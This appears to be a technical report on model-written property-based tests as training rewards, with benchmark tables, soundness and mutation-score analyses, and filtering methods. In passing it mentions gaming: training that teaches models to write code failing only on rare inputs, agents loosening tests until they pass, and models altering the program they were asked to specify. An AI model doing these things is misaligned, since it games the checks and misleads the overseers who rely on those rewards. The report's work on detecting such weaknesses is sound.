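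The benchmark sorts bugs into three levels by the inputs needed to trigger them. The 87 bugs at level 1 need at most one constraint, such as a particular range of values. The 184 at level 2 need several constraints at once, and the 94 at level 3 need a sequence of calls or a comparison between runs. An agent gets the documentation, the faulty library and up to an hour. The main prompt requires at least five Hypothesis tests with 200 draws each.

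To score the result, the harness runs each test on the library with all its bugs present, then removes one bug and runs the test again. The agent has found that bug if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. This prevents an agent from earning credit with a test that always fails. However, a broad test that catches two bugs, which would be fine in a reward, gets credit for neither because it still fails after the harness removes one of them.

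The table gives the average share of bugs found, the share of problems on which the agent found every bug, and two causes of failure. Jing and colleagues sampled 20 missed bugs for each of the eight original models to identify the causes. They added Claude Opus 4.8 later and did not sample its missed bugs.

| Model | Bugs found | All bugs in a problem | Misses from `assume()` | Misses from wrong range |
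|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 67.0% | 40% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 61.8% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 56.0% | 40% | 20% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 63.0% | 75% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 37.0% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 38.7% | 50% | 20% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 41.0% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 25.7% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 21.0% | 5% | 20% |

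The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is within the margin of error. Averaged over the eight original models, agents found 66% of the bugs at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 51% at level 3.

Of the 160 sampled misses, 31% came from an `assume()` that discarded the triggering inputs and another 31% from a range that excluded them or made them very unlikely. In one case, the bug appeared only when two values were equal, and Sonnet 4.6 had written `assume(val1 != val2)`. In another, the bug occurred at boundary seconds in a cache's expiry time, and DeepSeek V3.2 drew the time from all integers. Wrong assertions caused another 21% of the misses.

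Only one of the 160 misses was attributed to a property that was too weak. That is probably an undercount, since the classification relied on fixed patterns such as `is not None` to identify weak assertions. With 20 misses per model, each one changes a model's figure by five percentage points. But the main finding is plausible and easy to act on. Models exclude inputs that look awkward, and those are often the ones that reveal a fault. Jing and colleagues suggest warning against this in the prompt, though they have not tested whether a warning works.

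Drawing more inputs helps only if the test can already trigger the bug. No model reliably found either of two bugs that illustrate this. One is in `bidict`, a two-way dictionary, and appears when a program updates one such dictionary with another. About 70% of inputs trigger it once a test makes that call, but agents rarely wrote the call, so more draws would not have helped. The other, in a library for TOML configuration files, appears only when a file splits one table into at least three sections with other tables in between. A generator that can produce such a file may still not do so in 200 draws. For narrow triggers, Jing and colleagues recommend 1,000 draws or more.

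### What injected bugs can show

With injected bugs, researchers know every fault and which inputs trigger it, so they can count the bugs a test misses. They can't do this in real software, because nobody knows how many bugs remain. Injected bugs also let researchers test different models on the same problems and determine whether the generator or the assertion caused a miss.

These results don't measure what share of ordinary mistakes a model's tests would catch. Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned problems on which both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 found every bug, so the benchmark is harder than an unfiltered set. They matched only four of the 365 bugs to faults from real projects. Wrong answers to a programming exercise may also fail on far more inputs than a bug deep in a mature library. Tests used as a reward could catch more than 83% of those wrong answers, or fewer if training teaches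 a model to write code that fails only on rare inputs.

High recall also doesn't mean that the tests would make a good reward. Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 22 test functions per problem, and the benchmark gives credit if one of them exposes the bug, even if several others fail on correct code. In that case, a reward that required a program to pass every test would reject every correct program.

### Checking a generator before training

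The discard rate is the easiest thing to check. Hypothesis prints the numbers of passing, failing and invalid test cases when run with `--hypothesis-show-statistics`. Its `filter_too_much` check, described in Hypothesis' *Health checks*, warns about tests that filter out too many inputs. By default this check stops the test with an error, which the scoring code must not count as a failure of the candidate program.

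A test can discard few inputs and still miss a bug. Two integers drawn from a wide range are seldom equal, so `assume(val1 != val2)` discards very little, yet it removes every input that could reveal a bug limited to equal values. Someone has to read the conditions and check whether the specification excludes those inputs. Naziri and colleagues recommend that test-writing agents record the inputs they exclude, which would make this check easier.

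The next check is the distribution of the inputs that remain. Hypothesis's `event()` function attaches a label to each test case, and the statistics report how often each label occurred. For `factorize`, the useful label is whether a square greater than 1 divides the input:

```python
repeated = any(n % (d * d) == 0 for d in range(2, math.isqrt(n) + 1))
event(f"repeated prime factor: {repeated}")
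```

The label should appear in roughly 39% of cases with `any_n`, or somewhat more given the extra powers of two. If it never appears, the generator has the gap described at the start. For lists, useful labels include the length and whether any element occurs twice.

The most direct check is to run the test on programs with known faults, such as the one that drops repeats and the one with the wrong comparison. The fraction of inputs on which each program fails is an estimate of *p*, and the formula then gives the number of draws needed. If 10,000 independent draws produce no failure, *p* is probably below 3 in 10,000, so a reward based on 200 draws would catch the fault at most about 6% of the time.

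When a faulty program passes the test, the trainer can find the cause by checking the property on an input that the program gets wrong, such as 12. If the property accepts the wrong answer, the property is too weak. If it rejects the answer, the generator did not produce 12, and the trainer can widen the generator or add `@example(12)`, which makes Hypothesis try that input on every run.

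## Checking that the properties are true

Widening a generator helps only if the property is sound. If a correct program can violate the property on some valid input, a wider generator draws that input more often, and more correct programs fail. A trainer therefore has to find the false properties before training starts, and it helps to know roughly how many to expect.

Published figures on the correctness of model-written property-based tests range from 13% to more than 95%, mostly because they measure different things. Some give the share of a model's tests that are valid. Others give the share of properties that are sound, usually counting only those in valid tests. A third group gives the share of examined failures that come from real bugs. The share of sound properties matters most for a reward, because invalid tests are easy to spot by the errors they raise, and the share of failures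 that come from real bugs depends as much on the program being tested as on the tests.

### A baseline from 2023

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) measured validity and soundness by running the tests. The study first appeared in July 2023, but two of its three models date from 2024. Their tool, Proptest-AI, gave a model the documentation of one Python method. It either requested a test in a single prompt, or used one prompt to request up to five properties and a second to request a test of each. The models did this five times for each of 40 methods from ten libraries.

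The researchers called every resulting test function 1,000 times. A test was valid if no call raised an error other than a failed assertion, and sound if no assertion failed. They used the libraries as the reference.

| Model and method | Tests written | Valid | Valid and sound | Sound share of valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two prompts | 733 | 400 | 306 | 76.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus, two prompts | 931 | 423 | 289 | 68.3% |
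| Gemini 1.5 Pro, two prompts | 799 | 209 | 124 | 59.3% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 212 | 97 | 54 | 55.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, one prompt | 215 | 53 | 16 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompt | 220 | 39 | 25 | 64.1% |
| All | 3,110 | 1,221 | 814 | 66.7% |

The often-quoted 41.74% is 306 out of 733 tests. Of the other 427, 333 raised errors of their own, and only 94 ran cleanly and then failed an assertion. So most of the failures came from coding mistakes rather than false properties. The example test printed in the paper seems to contain such a mistake. It tries to read `ndim`, a NumPy array attribute, from a plain Python list, so as printed it would crash on every call.

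Vikram and colleagues also had people read the documentation and judge whether individual assertions from the valid tests were sound. They judged 173 of 219 assertions (79%) sound, and the rate for each of the three models was between 74% and 83%. That is much higher than 41.74%, but a reward usually requires a program to pass several properties. If each property had a 79% chance of being sound, independently of the others, there would be only a 9% chance that all ten properties in a set of ten were sound.

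The labels also show how well running a test detects unsoundness. Every test that failed an assertion in the 1,000 calls contained an assertion that the raters had labeled unsound, so precision was 100%. The calls exposed all but one of the tests with an unsound assertion, so recall was 97%. The 1,000 inputs for the missed test did not include the edge case that breaks its assertion. The perfect precision depends on the libraries being correct. Vikram and colleagues assumed that a failed assertion more likely meant a false property than a bug in the library, and they call this a weak assumption. It is reasonable for widely used Python libraries but less so for a newly written reference solution.

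### What failures on mature software can show

In the largest recent study, Naziri and colleagues counted failures instead. They ran Proptest-AI and Maaz and colleagues' agent on ten programs: JAX and PyTorch, the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB, the compilers GCC and Clang, the system tools OpenSSH and cronie, and the language-model serving engines vLLM and SGLang. Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash wrote tests, but the researchers examined only the failures from Opus 5's tests.

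Repeated failures within each test were merged, and two people classified 30 random failures per tool. A failure counted as real if the program violated its documentation, had a security defect, or disagreed with another implementation of the same specified behaviour. It did not count if the test expected something the documentation leaves open.

| Tool | Tests | Distinct failures | Real failures in sample | 95% interval |
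|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2,352 | 627 | 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% |
| Proptest-AI | 6,853 | 1,298 | 4 of 30 | 5% to 30% |

The figures of 70% for the agent and 87% for Proptest-AI are shares of sampled failures, not of all properties, and most tests never appear in the sample. If 70% of the agent's 627 failures were false, that is about 440. Even if each came from a different test, they would involve fewer than a fifth of its 2,352 tests. The same calculation gives at most 16% for Proptest-AI. Proptest-AI may therefore have had no more false properties per test than the agent, despite its lower share of real failures. These are rough estimates, and they miss any false property that happened not to fail.

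A little algebra shows why the two shares come apart. Let *u* be the share of properties that are unsound, and suppose that they all fail. Let *b* be the share of sound properties that expose a bug. Then the share of failures that are real is

$$\frac{(1-u)\,b}{(1-u)\,b + u}$$

Suppose that 5% of the properties are unsound for both a mature program and a buggy one. If 2% of the sound properties expose a bug in the mature program, only 28% of its failures come from real bugs. If half of the sound properties expose a bug in the buggy program, 90% of its failures do.

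Results on newly written software fit this pattern. In Shukla and colleagues' study of 25 agent-built applications, the reviewer tied 193 of the requirements-first agent's 204 failing tests to a bug, and 186 of the code-only agent's 193. Opus 5 wrote these tests, and most of its failing tests on the ten mature programs were false alarms. Part of the difference may come from the reviewer, which was also Opus 5, but people who checked 25 of the bugs confirmed all of them.

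A test that fails on code with a known bug may still be wrong. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, Java tests whose inputs trigger real bugs and asked them to write the missing assertions. When the models were given the whole class, 71% of the completed tests failed on the faulty version, but only 54% both failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. So about a quarter of the tests that failed on the faulty version also failed on the corrected one.

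Careful screening can remove most false alarms. In a separate bug hunt by Naziri and colleagues, a model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of 180 reports, maintainers confirmed 109 and rejected 3, with the rest still pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had already been reported by other people. The researchers did not check the failures that the model discarded, so nobody knows how many of those were real bugs.

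A documented source does not guarantee that a property is true. The labelling model traced the property to documentation in 78% of tests and to code in 14%, and could not identify a source in about 5%. That 5% is not a hallucination rate, because a property without a source can still be true and a test can misread a documented one. The labels are also uncertain, since a second model agreed with the first on only 75% of the tests it rechecked.

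### Properties that people approved

People also overlook exceptions when they read a property. In *PropGen*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 explore 12 Android apps, record what happened when it used each feature, and turn the recordings into general rules. Each rule has a precondition on the current screen, a series of actions and an expected result. Two annotators from outside the research team judged 912 of the 985 rules to be faithful descriptions of the feature. The study calls these rules valid, but this report uses "valid" in a different sense.

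The researchers then tested each app for six hours, and 127 of the 985 properties raised false alarms. At least 54 of those 127 came from rules the annotators had approved, since they had rejected only 73. Some of these errors may have arisen when the model translated the rules into code, a step the annotators did not judge.

One rule for a note-taking app required that, after the user attached a photo, the app return to a page headed "Notes" and show the photo as a thumbnail. Both happened in the recording, but the app returns to the archive if the user opened the note from there, and its compact view shows a small icon instead of a thumbnail. PropGen loosened the rule to allow either page and either form. The new version then exposed a real bug, in which the photo disappeared if the user had opened the audio recorder first.

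PropGen repaired 118 of the 127 properties. It changed the expected result in 64 of them, the precondition in 53 and the actions in one. It could not repair the other nine. In five of those it misidentified the faulty part of the property, and in four its revision strayed from what the property was meant to test.

The 93% success rate depends on human help. A person first had to decide that each violation was a false alarm. The revised rule then had to hold on both the original recording and the execution that had caused the alarm. A rule that is always true would pass both checks, so a person also had to confirm that the revised rule still served its original purpose. If nobody confirmed that the alarm was false, the tool could loosen a correct rule until it no longer caught a real bug. The same danger arises when an agent revises its tests until they pass.

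In the PropGen study, Xiong and colleagues also gave the same model only each app's official description and asked for 20 properties per app. None of the 240 properties was usable, because they referred to buttons and features that did not exist. Such invented details are less of a problem for programming exercises, which usually specify the function's name, inputs and outputs.

### Why models assert things that are not required

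A *hallucinated invariant* is a property that the model generates but the specification does not require. The examples in these studies have several causes, and each cause needs a different fix.

Some properties are true only under an unstated assumption. GPT-4 wrote a test for `find_cycle`, a function in the graph library NetworkX, which asserts that a graph without a cycle has fewer edges than nodes. This is true of undirected graphs, but the test could also generate directed ones. The directed edges A→B, A→C and B→C join three nodes without forming a cycle, so the assertion fails with three edges and three nodes. The function's documentation does not mention the rule. The test should either generate only undirected graphs or drop the assertion.

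Other properties miss an edge case. GPT-4 also tested `isocalendar`, the Python method that gives a date's ISO year and week. The test requires the ISO year to match the ordinary year, or to be one year later if the date falls in week 1. This is right for late December but not for early January, when a date can belong to the previous ISO year. For example, 1 January 2021 is in week 53 of 2020. If the generator drew years, months and days uniformly, only about 0.23% of inputs would break the property. Even so, a correct program would fail about 21% of runs with 100 inputs, which would make the property a poor reward, and a check with 1,000 calls would miss the mistake about 10% of the time.

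If a property's precondition is too broad, the test applies a true rule to inputs that the rule doesn't cover. A test written by Gemini 1.5 Pro required NumPy's `cumsum`, which computes running totals, to return an array of the same shape as its input. According to the documentation, the shapes are the same only if the array has one dimension or the caller names an axis. Otherwise the function flattens the array, so an input of shape (1, 1) gives an output of shape (1,). A generator can also produce inputs that the rule doesn't cover. GPT-4's test for `timedelta`, Python's type for lengths of time, drew numbers of days and weeks with no upper limit, and Python raises an error when the total is too large. Vikram and colleagues count this test as invalid instead of unsound, but as a reward it would also fail correct programs.

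Numerical tolerance causes trouble because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to NumPy's documentation, the last running total from `cumsum` may therefore differ from `sum`. GPT-4's test allowed for this by comparing the two only for arrays that are not floating-point, which is sound but leaves floating-point arrays unchecked. A small percentage tolerance would work for most of them, but it fails when large terms cancel. Adding 10<sup>16</sup>, 1 and −10<sup>16</sup> from left to right gives 0, although the true sum is 1. The tolerance should therefore scale with the size of the terms rather than the result.

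Analogy misled the agent that expected `LookupDict` to behave like a dictionary, but it can also reveal real bugs. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the agent expected ArangoDB's `SUBSTITUTE` function to give the same result as Python's `str.replace`. Instead, `SUBSTITUTE` returned null for an empty string, and the developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day. According to ArangoDB's manual, `SUBSTITUTE` replaces all occurrences of the search text, but there was no such basis for expecting `LookupDict` to act like a dictionary. A reviewer should therefore ask for the sentence in the specification that supports the analogy.

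The photo rule shows another cause, which is treating one correct result as the only one. A property with this error still passes on the reference solution whenever the reference happens to give the expected result.

### Filtering out unsound properties

A filter can catch most of these mistakes by running each property on programs and answers already known to be right:

1. Run the test on a trusted reference solution. If the test raises an error of its own, fix the code but leave the assertions alone. If an assertion fails, or the reference rejects an input, set the property aside for review.
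2. Run it on several other correct programs, written independently.
3. Check the property against known input-output pairs, such as the worked examples in the problem statement.
4. Review everything that failed, and then repair the property, drop it or correct the reference.

Checking a property against the reference takes far more random inputs than computing the reward. A property that passes 1,000 random calls could still be false for up to about 3 inputs in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A correct program could then fail up to 26% of reward runs that use 100 inputs each. Getting that below 1% takes about 30,000 passing calls. Storing the inputs that will be used for scoring and running the reference on those takes less computation, and counterexamples among other inputs then can't affect the reward.

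Existing test suites give a weaker check. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tests model-written postconditions, which are conditions on a function's result. It accepts a set of postconditions as correct if the original function satisfies them throughout the developers' test suite, and it uses only functions whose tests run at least 90% of the lines. But tests can run a line without trying its edge cases. For example, a test with one ordinary date can run every line of a date function and still miss the few days in January that break the `isocalendar` property.

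The second step looks for properties that allow only one of several correct answers. Suppose the `factorize` task did not say that the factors must be in order. A reference that happens to sort them would pass the sorting check, but a correct program that returns [3, 2, 2] for 12 would fail. The other programs help only if they differ, so they should come from different people or models. Xu and colleagues found in their experiments that programs from the same model shared many bugs, and such programs may share arbitrary choices too.

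The third step doesn't require running a program. It is easy if the oracle is a separate function:

```python
def check_factors(n, factors):
    return (math.prod(factors) == n
            and all(is_prime(p) for p in factors)
            and factors == sorted(factors))

known = [(2, [2]), (7, [7]), (12, [2, 2, 3]), (9_973, [9_973])]
assert all(check_factors(n, out) for n, out in known)
```

The false rule that every factor is smaller than *N* would fail here on 7. A metamorphic relation needs a related set of pairs, such as the factors of 3, 4 and 12. The pairs must come from a trusted source, not a model. When Jing and colleagues asked models for tests without mentioning property-based testing, the models wrote example tests, and wrong expected values caused 59% of the sampled misses.

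The pattern of failures usually suggests where the mistake is:

| Result | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every program fails | Unsound property, or a generator that draws invalid inputs | Whether the specification allows the input and requires the property |
| Only the reference fails | Faulty reference | The reference's output on the counterexample |
| The reference passes and another program fails | Property that is too specific, or a fault in the other program | Whether the specification allows the other program's output |
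| Every program passes, but a known pair fails | Wrong pair, or an input that the generator never draws | The source of the pair, and the generator |

Reviewers should judge the property against the specification instead of asking whether the failure looks like a bug. The two raters who judged assertions against a single method's documentation for Vikram and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa was 0.69 for the raters who judged failures for Naziri and colleagues, and only 0.31 for the bug reports of Maaz and colleagues. The samples also differed, so what the raters were asked may not fully explain the gap, but raters can probably answer a narrow question about a written rule more consistently.

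If a property fails review, dropping it is often safer than repairing it, since a model can easily write another. But if the reviewer always drops properties that fail on edge cases, the remaining ones may test only ordinary inputs. When an important property fails, the reviewer should make the smallest change that lets it accept the correct output, then rerun the whole filter.

Passing the filter doesn't make a property useful. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) calls correctness on a set of tests "necessary but not sufficient", since a property that accepts everything would also pass.

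### When the reference is wrong

A faulty reference makes the filter throw away the good properties that can detect the fault. Suppose the reference is the version of `factorize` that uses < instead of ≤ and returns [2, 9] for 18. It fails the primality check, so a trainer who trusts the reference deletes the check. Every candidate with the same fault then gets full reward, and a program that returns [*N*] for every *N* can get full reward too.

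The filter can also keep a false property if the reference is wrong in the same way, as with the fault-enforcing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues found. This is most likely if the model read the reference before writing its properties. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* found no significant difference in correctness between prompts with and without the reference, so leaving it out may have little effect on whether the properties are correct.

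How often a property fails does not reliably show whether the property or the reference is at fault. Vikram and colleagues reasonably suggest that an assertion that fails on a large share of inputs is probably unsound. But the `isocalendar` property is also unsound and fails on very few inputs, while the faulty `factorize` fails a correct property on about 3% of inputs. The trainer has to look at the counterexample or check whether independent programs also fail on it.

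A test can also use part of the faulty program as its reference. In one case Jing and colleagues describe, Grok 4.1 Fast tested a calendar library by writing out a calendar and reading it back with the library's own parser, which contained the bug. A separate parser, or a direct check of the written text, would have avoided relying on the faulty code.

Many new training tasks have no reference solution, so only the known pairs and the review can be used to check their properties. If a task has a trusted reference and only one right answer for each input, the trainer can compare outputs directly and does not need properties. The full filter is therefore most useful for tasks with several right answers, and for measuring how reliable a property writer is. To measure this, a trainer can run the same model and prompt on similar tasks that have trusted solutions and count the unsound properties.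 If a random sample of 300 properties contains none, the true share of unsound properties is probably below 1%. That estimate applies to tasks without references only if they are about as hard and as clearly specified.

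## Checking that the properties are strong enough

A property can be true of every correct program and still be nearly useless as a reward. The property "`factorize` returns a list" passes every check in the previous section, but it accepts a program that returns an empty list for every input. To measure a property's strength, a trainer has to count how many wrong programs or wrong answers it rejects.

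### How a true property can check almost nothing

All of these tests pass on a correct `factorize`, and all of them also pass on useless programs:

| Weakness | Example | What else passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | `factorize(n) == factorize(n)` | Any program that gives the same answer twice |
| Type or length check | `isinstance(factors, list)` | A program that always returns `[]` |
| Precondition that nothing meets | Assertions that run only `if n < 2`, with a generator that starts at 2 | Any program that does not crash |
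| Exception handler that hides failures | The call and the assertions inside `try`, then `except Exception: pass` | Any program, even one that always crashes |
| Partial rule | The list is sorted and its product is *N* | A program that returns `[N]` |

The partial rule is the complete property without its primality check. This weakness is the hardest to spot because the rule does catch some bugs. But a program that just returns [*N*], without factorising anything, passes the rule and gets full reward. Its output is right only when *N* is prime, which is true of 1,229 of the 9,999 whole numbers from 2 to 10,000, so it is wrong on 88% of those inputs. Requiring every element to be prime fixes this.

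Tautologies are rarely as obvious as the one in the table. Suppose a model adds the primality check but uses the candidate program to perform it:

```python
assert all(factorize(p) == [p] for p in factors)
```

Checking that a factor is prime by calling `factorize` on it is sound, because a prime number's only prime factor is itself. But the program that returns [*N*] still passes, because the test calls `factorize(N)` again, gets [*N*], and accepts *N* as prime.

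A property can miss a fault if it computes the expected value with the code it is testing. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval whose width should be twice their turn radius. An artificial fault changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% too narrow. The property allowed an error of only 6% but still passed because it computed the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed. Removing such dependences raised the share of faults that the tests caught in that module from 26% to 46%, without adding an assertion. These figures come from one system and 46 artificial faults. Standard checks for vacuous properties miss the problem because the assertion runs and would fail if only the expected width or only the actual width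 changed.

Preconditions that exclude every input also occur in practice. Houdini, an older tool, fills in templates to write specifications for Java programs, then removes the parts that a verifier (a program that tries to prove code correct) can refute. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined the Houdini specifications that the verifier had accepted. Of those that included a condition on the result, 90.7% had a precondition that excluded every valid test input.

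An exception handler can also be too broad even if it hides only some failures. The `isocalendar` test that GPT-4 wrote for Vikram and colleagues draws the year, month and day separately, so it sometimes tries to build an invalid date such as 30 February. The whole test sits inside a handler that ignores `ValueError`, the error Python raises for such dates. The test still catches failed assertions, because they raise a different error, but a version of `isocalendar` that raised `ValueError` on every date would pass. The handler needs to cover only the line that builds the date.

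A trainer can catch many of these weaknesses by running the full set of properties on a few deliberately useless programs, such as ones that raise an error or return nothing, an empty list or the input itself. For `factorize`, the set should also reject the program that returns [*N*]. Testing the properties together makes sense because a partial rule is harmless if the other properties cover what it misses.

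### Mutation score and property coverage

Real candidates are more likely to contain a small mistake in otherwise sensible code. Mutation testing imitates this by running the test on many mutants of a correct program and counting how many it *kills*, or rejects. Here is a correct `factorize`:

```python
def factorize(n):
    factors, d = [], 2
    while d * d <= n:
        while n % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
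            n //= d
        d += 1
    if n > 1:
        factors.append(n)
    return factors
```

The table compares three properties on six mutants, assuming that the generator draws enough inputs to expose every fault. All three properties require a sorted list with product *N*. The second adds the check that calls `factorize` again, and the third uses a separate `is_prime` function instead.

| Change | Effect | Sorted, product *N* | Plus `factorize(p) == [p]` | Plus `is_prime(p)` |
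|---|---|---|---|---|
| `d * d < n` | 18 gives [2, 9] | passes | passes | killed |
| `d += 2` | 15 gives [15] | passes | passes | killed |
| Inner `while` becomes `if` | 12 gives [2, 6] | passes | killed | killed |
| Last factor goes first | 6 gives [3, 2] | killed | killed | killed |
| Last factor left out | 6 gives [2] | killed | killed | killed |
| `d <= n` | Same output, slower | passes | passes | passes |

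The final row is an *equivalent mutant*. Its code differs from the original but its output never does, so no sound property can kill it. The mutation score therefore leaves such mutants out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The scores are 2/5, 3/5 and 5/5. With the equivalent mutant included, even the complete property would score 5/6. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) also excludes duplicates and mutants that do not compile. No automatic method can recognise every equivalent mutant, so published scores usually understate strength slightly.

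Mutation scores can be too low or too high, as an example from Misu and colleagues shows. They scored specifications for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter by counting how many of 33 mutants failed verification. An exact specification scored only 0.94, because two mutants behaved just like the original. A specification that constrained nothing scored 0.09, because the verifier could not handle some of the altered code. Similarly, a mutant that crashes will fail a test even if the test asserts nothing, so only failed assertions should count towards a property's strength.

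Judging a single property needs more care because, as *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) points out, a mutant can change a program in ways unrelated to the property. For example, if a program returns prime factors in ascending order, a check that the output is sorted should not be expected to reject [2, 9] for 18, even though 9 is not prime.

Vikram and colleagues therefore tie each mutant to a documented property. Their *property mutants* run the original function and then alter its output so that it breaks that property. A test covers a property if it is valid and sound and kills at least one of the property's mutants:

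$$\text{property coverage} = \frac{\text{properties covered}}{\text{documented properties}}$$

For `factorize`, multiplying two factors together breaks primality, dropping a factor breaks the product, and reversing the list breaks the order. A test that checks only that the list is sorted and has product *N* catches the last two errors but not the first, so its coverage is 2/3.

GPT-4 extracted five properties from the documentation of each of the 40 Python methods in the study. With two prompts and five attempts, its tests covered 20.5% of the 200 properties, the best result of any model and method. Weak assertions only partly explain this low figure. GPT-4's valid and sound tests killed 52% of the property mutants on average, but most of its tests were not both valid and sound. The mutants are also imperfect. One reverses the output of NumPy's `cumsum` to break the property that running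 totals never decrease, but that property is false when the array contains negative numbers.

Asking for more tests seems to help little. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found correlations of −0.11 to 0.10 between the number of tests in a model-written suite and its mutation score. Getting a larger share of properties to run may not help either. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), prompts with two worked examples gave the largest share of properties that ran, but did not raise the mutation score.

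### Scoring a property on right and wrong answers

Misu and colleagues avoid equivalent mutants by altering outputs instead of programs. They start from inputs with known correct outputs and change each output in up to five ways, such as adding 1 to a number. They then compute two scores for the postcondition:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{correct outputs accepted}}{\text{correct outputs}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs}}$$

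The correctness score estimates soundness, and the completeness score estimates strength. Two similar scores measure the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits and the share of invalid inputs that it excludes. A verifier decides each check, and checks that it cannot decide don't count toward the scores.

In a small example, the correct answers are [7] for 7 and [2, 2, 3] for 12. The wrong answers are [] and [1, 7] for 7, and [12], [3, 4], [2, 3] and [3, 2, 2] for 12.

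| Property | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | 2/2 | 0/6 |
| Sorted, product *N* | 2/2 | 3/6 |
| Sorted, product *N*, all prime | 2/2 | 6/6 |
| The same, and every factor smaller than *N* | 1/2 | 6/6 |
| `false` | 0/2 | 6/6 |

`true` gets a perfect correctness score and `false` gets a perfect completeness score, so neither score means much alone.

Misu and colleagues applied the scores to 14,934 Java specifications that a verifier had already accepted. Most came from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest from older tools. Only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both correctness and completeness. Another 18.9% had perfect correctness but completeness below 0.25. About a quarter scored zero on every measure, either because they had no postcondition or because the model had changed the program it was meant to describe. The scores are a rough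 guide, since the 0.75 threshold agreed with two human raters on whether a specification was adequate in 67 of 100 cases.

Altered outputs are reliably wrong only if each input has a single right answer. If the `factorize` task allowed any order, [3, 2, 2] would be a correct answer for 12, and a good property would lose marks for accepting it. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) state in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* that a postcondition must reject every unintended output, but their tests allow only one intended output per input. This restriction suits many programming exercises, but it may also encourage overly strict specifications. Two of the 188 specifications that their system wrote added requirements, such as a tie-breaking rule, that the task did not contain.

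Where the assumption holds, the method is useful and takes little effort. One draft specification for a yes-or-no question required the array to be a rotated sorted array if the answer was "yes". It set no condition for "no", so a program that always answers "no" would pass. Flipping the expected answer immediately exposed the gap. Feng and colleagues also found postconditions that were too weak in the reference specifications of two published benchmarks, 12 of 189 in one and 16 of 161 in the other.

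### Correct far more often than complete

*POSTCONDBENCH* measures both qualities on 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java, with about 24 mutants per method. To remove equivalent mutants, the researchers kept only those that failed the project's own tests. They also discarded mutants that crashed. A model and two experts then wrote postconditions that killed every remaining mutant, so a perfect score is possible for each method.

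A set of postconditions counts as complete if it passes the benchmark's correctness check and kills every mutant. The models worked from the code, the description or both, and the table shows single-attempt results averaged over these three settings.

| Model | Correct | Complete | Complete share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
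| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

The gap between correctness and completeness was widest when the models saw only the description, which is usually all that someone writing a reward for a new task has. But the completeness figures make the property sets look weaker than they are, because a single surviving mutant makes a set incomplete. A set with an independent 95% chance of killing each of 24 mutants would kill all of them only 29% of the time. Short methods were also much easier. With only the code to read, Claude's completeness was 38.8% for methods under 20 lines and 7.6% for methods of 40 lines or more.

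The researchers examined 50 mutants that survived correct postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude. In 78% of them, the postconditions checked the returned value too loosely, often testing only its type, a broad range or a special case. About a third of all the misses involved simple values such as numbers, so complicated data was not the main obstacle. In a separate sample of 50 incorrect sets of postconditions, 54% misused the specification language and 34% asserted behaviour that neither the code nor the documentation supported.

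### Tightening a property with wrong programs

If a model can write a wrong program that passes a test, that program shows exactly what the test fails to check. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built this idea into PROBE, a system of cooperating agents that writes property-based tests for existing Python functions:

1. PROBE reads the conditions under which the function raises an error and infers which inputs are valid. For a covariance function, these are two lists of equal length with at least two elements.
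2. A planner looks for related functions, such as a decoder for an encoder, and proposes properties. It must support each one with documentation, code or a mathematical convention.
3. A generator writes the test and runs it on the real function. If the test fails, a validator decides whether the fault lies in the test code, the property or the library.
4. If the test passes, the validator writes a wrong version of the function that is meant to pass too.
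5. If the wrong version does pass, the planner tightens the property to exclude it and the generator rewrites the test. This can happen up to three times.

For a sorting function, the first test might check only that the output is in order. The validator then writes a sort that drops the last element, and this wrong program passes the test. The tightened property also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input. The method relies on it being easier to write one wrong program than a complete property.

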